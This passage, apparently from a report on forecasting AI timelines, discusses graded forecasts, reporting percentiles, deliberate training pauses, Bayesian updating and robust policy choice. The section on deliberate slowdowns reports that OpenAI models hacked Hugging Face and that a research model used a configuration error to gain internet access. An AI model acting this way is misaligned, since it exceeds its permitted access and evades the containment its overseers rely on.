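Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's measurable predictions with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Preliminary data from July 2026 raised this to 75%. The result depends on how they combine the predictions, since the median of the individual scores was already 84% in February. It also depends on what is measured. By METR's estimates, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the same scenario, but on real research tasks at OpenAI, the measure Naam prefers, progress from June to October was far slower than in the scenario. Because benchmarks, revenue and research speed can advance at different rates, a forecaster should record in advance which measure will count.

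| Forecast | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | AGI in 2010 | Too early |
| Cotra, 2022 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar in 2025 | Passed by 2023 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | $35 million for the largest run in 2024 | Passed by 2023 |
| Davidson, 2023 | Growth of compute and algorithms | Both grew faster |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Pace of measurable progress | About 75% of the prediction by July 2026 |
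| AI Futures model, August 2026 | Under 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November | Happened, if METR is right |

Forecasts of the inputs have mostly been too low. Forecasts of arrival dates can so far only be shown to be too early, because the milestone hasn't arrived. A forecast of 2010 has already failed, but nobody can yet show that 2116 is too late. Counting failed dates may therefore make forecasters look more over-optimistic than they are.

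*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says forecasts based on the brain's computing power have a surprisingly good record, because Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used that method around 2000 to predict AGI in the late 2020s. But Hans Moravec used the same method to predict 2010, then changed his date to 2040. If a method can produce dates 30 years apart, someone who uses it will probably end up with a good record.

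Lifland's experience shows how difficult it is to allow for unknown mistakes. The first model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he put his median at 2030 because he expected the model to contain errors. In December 2025 that caution looked justified, and he added time to the new model's date for the same reason. The evidence since then has pointed to earlier dates. Unknown errors are a reason to widen the range at both ends, but a forecaster needs a separate argument for moving the median.

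### Disagreement about limits and about milestones

Published forecasts differ far more than any of these revisions.

| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus and Manifold combined, 2025 | AGI, under several definitions | 50% by 2030 |
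| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2022 | Cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change | 13% by 2070 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2022 | World output more than 15% above any earlier year | 3.75% by 2070 |

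The forecasts differ in their conditions as well as their milestones. The AI Futures dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a long pause would not count against them, but the tournament's question about world output has no such condition. The forecasts also differ in age. The superforecasters stopped updating theirs in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Sarma and colleagues report that the two medians in the AI Impacts survey moved 13 and 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. They also find that the wording of a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

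A forecaster can separate the causes by holding one constant. The two AI Impacts medians can differ without any disagreement about chips or data. Hadshar kept the milestone and the requirement fixed and swapped only the inputs that determine growth, which moved the median by 40 years.

The tournament provides a rough estimate of how much doubts about compute and the choice of milestone each lower the forecast, but only for the superforecasters. With their own inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Asked directly, they gave 13% to AI that can replace human labour. They already accepted the growth rates behind the 35%, so the 22-point drop probably reflects doubts that the compute in Cotra's model would be enough. The further drop to 3.75% comes from changing the milestone to a jump in world output. The estimate is rough because the superforecasters' answers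 were inconsistent. They gave the jump a 3.75% chance by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, and the chance by the later date can't be lower.

Forecasters who agree on the milestone can still disagree about when it will arrive. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, TheZvi uses the same definition of a superhuman AI researcher as Lifland and colleagues and has read the same METR report, but puts the chance of one in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different dates.

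## Reporting, updating and using the forecast

A reader who sees only two forecasters' dates can't tell whether they disagree about the milestone, the requirement or the limits to scaling. A forecaster should therefore define the milestone and report several percentiles, the chance that the modelled route never reaches it, and a separate result for each assumed limit.

The table does this for the invented example with three equally likely slowdown points, assuming a 20% chance that no amount of compute in the range is enough. It shows how many years pass before the chance of arrival reaches each percentage.

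| Growth slows after (orders of magnitude) | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | Never by this route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.8 | 26 | 44 | 20% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 18 | 36 | 20% |
| 8 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 7.5 | 24 | 20% |
| All three, equally weighted | 1.5 | 4.0 | 16 | 38 | 20% |

A fair summary would be "The chance of arrival is 10% within 18 months, 25% within four years and 50% within 16 years. There is a 20% chance that the milestone never comes by this route. The median time to arrival is 7.5 years if growth slows late and 26 years if it slows early."

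It would be misleading to summarize the same distribution as "We expect arrival in about nine years, with an 80% range from one year to 35." Those numbers are correct only if the milestone arrives, a condition the summary omits. The word "expect" also suggests an average, but the average wait is infinite if the milestone might never come. Genewein and colleagues warn that with growth this fast, uncertainty widens so quickly that a mean or median may be of little use for decisions.

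It also helps to say which parts of the forecast rest on firm evidence. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends and capital investment as robust signals, the continuation of scaling laws as medium, and specific dates as weak. They also rate the general shift towards earlier dates as robust, because surveys, prediction markets and models all show it. That rating seems generous, since they note that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated.

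### Deliberate slowdowns

The table does not account for companies or governments choosing to slow down. The AI Futures Project's documentation used to imply that its dates allowed for such choices, but some of its forecasters had assumed they did not. Since August 2026, the project has forecast what would happen if progress were as fast as technically feasible.

The condition matters because leading developers have begun to slow down on purpose. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold on 18 August, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI restarted the largest run ten days later. In September it paused again because a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet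 access. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that the company expects to need more pauses as new problems appear.

Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (WPXI, 30 November) reported that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the decision. According to one reader of that post, Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work, which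 could slow progress without looking like a pause.

So far the effect on arrival dates is small. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, losing six weeks of growth leaves it about 23% lower than it would have been. The effect on the arrival date could be smaller still, because new chips keep arriving during a pause and a competitor may reach transformative AI first. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

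Longer slowdowns would matter much more. Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wants rules that block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has kept up. To see how this could change a forecast, suppose there is a 50% chance of no deliberate slowdown, a 30% chance of a two-year halt and a 20% chance of a ten-year halt. Either halt would begin a year from now and stop all progress.

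| Condition | Arrival within 4 years | Arrival within 10 years | Median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deliberate slowdown | 25% | 42% | 16 |
| Two-year halt | 13% | 39% | 18 |
| Ten-year halt | 7% | 7% | 26 |
| Unconditional | 18% | 34% | 19 |

The first row is the conditional forecast. The last is the unconditional forecast, which is the average of the other three weighted by their probabilities. A pension fund needs the unconditional forecast because it has to plan for whatever happens. A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs the separate rows. If it used the 18% to argue that no slowdown was necessary, it would be relying on slowdowns that it might then decide against. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional questions, because decision-makers who know only that an event has a 20% chance learn little about whether their own actions would change that chance.

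A conditional forecast also needs a rule for when its condition has failed. Otherwise, a forecaster whose date passes can blame the miss on any pause, including those of 2026. The rule could be that the forecast no longer counts if the leading developers together stop frontier training for more than three months.

### Signs of a nearing limit

Forecasters can check four measurements each year to see whether growth is approaching a limit. The thresholds in the table are rough judgements based on the growth rates in earlier sections.

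| Indicator | A limit may be near | No limit in sight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | Grows less than twofold a year | Grows four- to fivefold a year |
| Lead times for data centres and chip factories | Lengthen by a year or more with each tenfold increase in compute | Stay the same as projects grow |
| Price of a fixed capability | Falls about 1.4-fold a year, as cheaper hardware alone would explain | Falls fivefold a year or more |
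| Performance at a fixed training budget | Improves less each year | Improves as much as before |

Lead times give the earliest warning, because companies plan large sites years before they use them. The other three change only once growth has begun to slow. Prices are the easiest to observe but can mislead. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year since 2023. Part of that fall comes from competition between sellers, so a price war could hide a slowdown in algorithmic progress.

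Compute growth can mislead in the other direction, because it also falls when developers choose to slow down. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A forecaster should therefore record deliberate delays alongside the measurements.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two developments that should make planners revise their assumptions about long timelines: AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. However, they warn against using such thresholds to trigger a specific policy automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks designed to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically in response. Requiring a new forecast when a threshold is crossed is easier to defend. Sarma and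 colleagues also consider yearly assessments too slow if transformative capabilities could emerge in the late 2020s.

### Updating on one year's growth

If a forecaster considers only the slowdown points at 3 and 8 orders of magnitude, and thinks the later one is twice as likely, the odds on the early slowdown are 1 to 2. Effective compute grows tenfold a year in both cases for the first three years, so growth figures from those years don't change the odds.

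In the fourth year, effective compute grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude if the slowdown was early and by 1 if it was not. Suppose that the milestone has not arrived and the measured growth is 0.3, or a doubling. Suppose also that measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4. The forecaster updates with Bayes' rule:

**new odds = old odds × (likelihood of the reading if growth has slowed / likelihood if it has not)**

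The reading is 0.1 away from the first prediction and 0.7 away from the second, so the ratio in brackets is

**e^((0.7² − 0.1²) / (2 × 0.4²)) = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5**

The new odds of an early slowdown are 4.5 to 2, which raises its probability from 33% to 69%. The chance that transformative AI arrives in the following six years falls from 30% to 19%. If the measurement errors were twice as large, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.5, and the probability of an early slowdown would rise to 42%.

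Suppose that developers had paused for half of that year. The two predictions would be 0.1 and 0.5, and the same reading of 0.3 would be equally far from both, so the odds would stay at 1 to 2. A forecaster who did not allow for the pause would wrongly conclude that scaling had probably reached its slowdown point.

### Choosing a policy without agreed probabilities

Governments have to make some decisions before conclusive evidence arrives. Acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting can leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

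*Scenario analysis* is one way to plan without agreeing on probabilities. Planners describe several different futures and ask what they would need to do in each. The International AI Safety Report's four scenarios for 2030, which range from a stall to acceleration, can be used this way. Sarma and colleagues compare the method to defence planning, in which officials prepare for a conflict over Taiwan even if they consider it unlikely. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, would have large consequences and lack adequate preparation.

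Scenarios show what could go wrong but do not determine which policy to choose. To compare policies systematically, analysts can use *robust decision making*. They calculate how each policy would perform in many possible futures, often thousands, and look for the conditions under which it does badly. They then revise the policy to deal with those conditions and test it again. They aim for a policy that does tolerably well in every plausible future, even if another policy would be better in some of them. One measure of performance is *regret*, the difference between a policy's result and the best result available in the same future.

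For example, Sarma and colleagues argue that governments can wait until AI causes measurable job losses before they expand support for displaced workers, but that they have to prepare in advance. Retraining programmes, portable benefits and funds for higher unemployment insurance take years of legislation and administration to set up.

The next table compares this policy with two simpler ones. The costs are invented, in billions of dollars, and include public spending and harm to workers. Regret is in brackets.

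| Policy | AI progress stalls | Gradual automation | Fast automation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing until jobs disappear | 0 (0) | 40 (10) | 200 (120) | 120 |
| Expand support in full now | 50 (50) | 60 (30) | 80 (0) | 50 |
| Prepare now, expand when job losses appear | 10 (10) | 30 (0) | 100 (20) | 20 |

Preparing now is the best policy in only one of the three futures, but it is close to the best in the other two. It works only if the preparations are ready in time. If they take three years, a government needs to estimate the chance that fast automation will arrive sooner. In the earlier example, the milestone has a 20% chance of arriving within three years for all three slowdown points, so a government could use that figure without knowing when growth will slow. Sarma and colleagues accept that many preparations would come too late on the shortest credible timelines,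 and recommend starting immediately with those that governments can complete quickly.

A sceptic can object that robustness still depends on a judgement of probability, because someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. Adding a single future can change the result. Suppose that analysts add a sudden collapse of office work, in which doing nothing costs 1,000, expanding support now costs 500, and preparing now costs 700. Preparing now then has a regret of 200, and expanding support in full has the smallest maximum regret, however unlikely the collapse is. Sarma and colleagues recognise this danger, noting that appealing to catastrophic risks can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending, while the costs of excessive caution, such as research that nobody pursues, are hard to count.

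The objection is correct, but analysts can make the judgement visible by working out which probabilities would justify the choice. If the three original futures are equally likely, preparing now has a lower expected cost than expanding support in full as long as the chance of a collapse is below about 8%. Leaving out the collapse therefore amounts to judging that its probability is below that level.

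Without the collapse, preparing now has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of fast automation is between about 9% and 60%, however the rest of the probability is divided. Two officials who put that chance at 15% and 50% can therefore support the same policy. If one of them thinks it is 5% or 70%, they may have to settle their disagreement about the forecast first.
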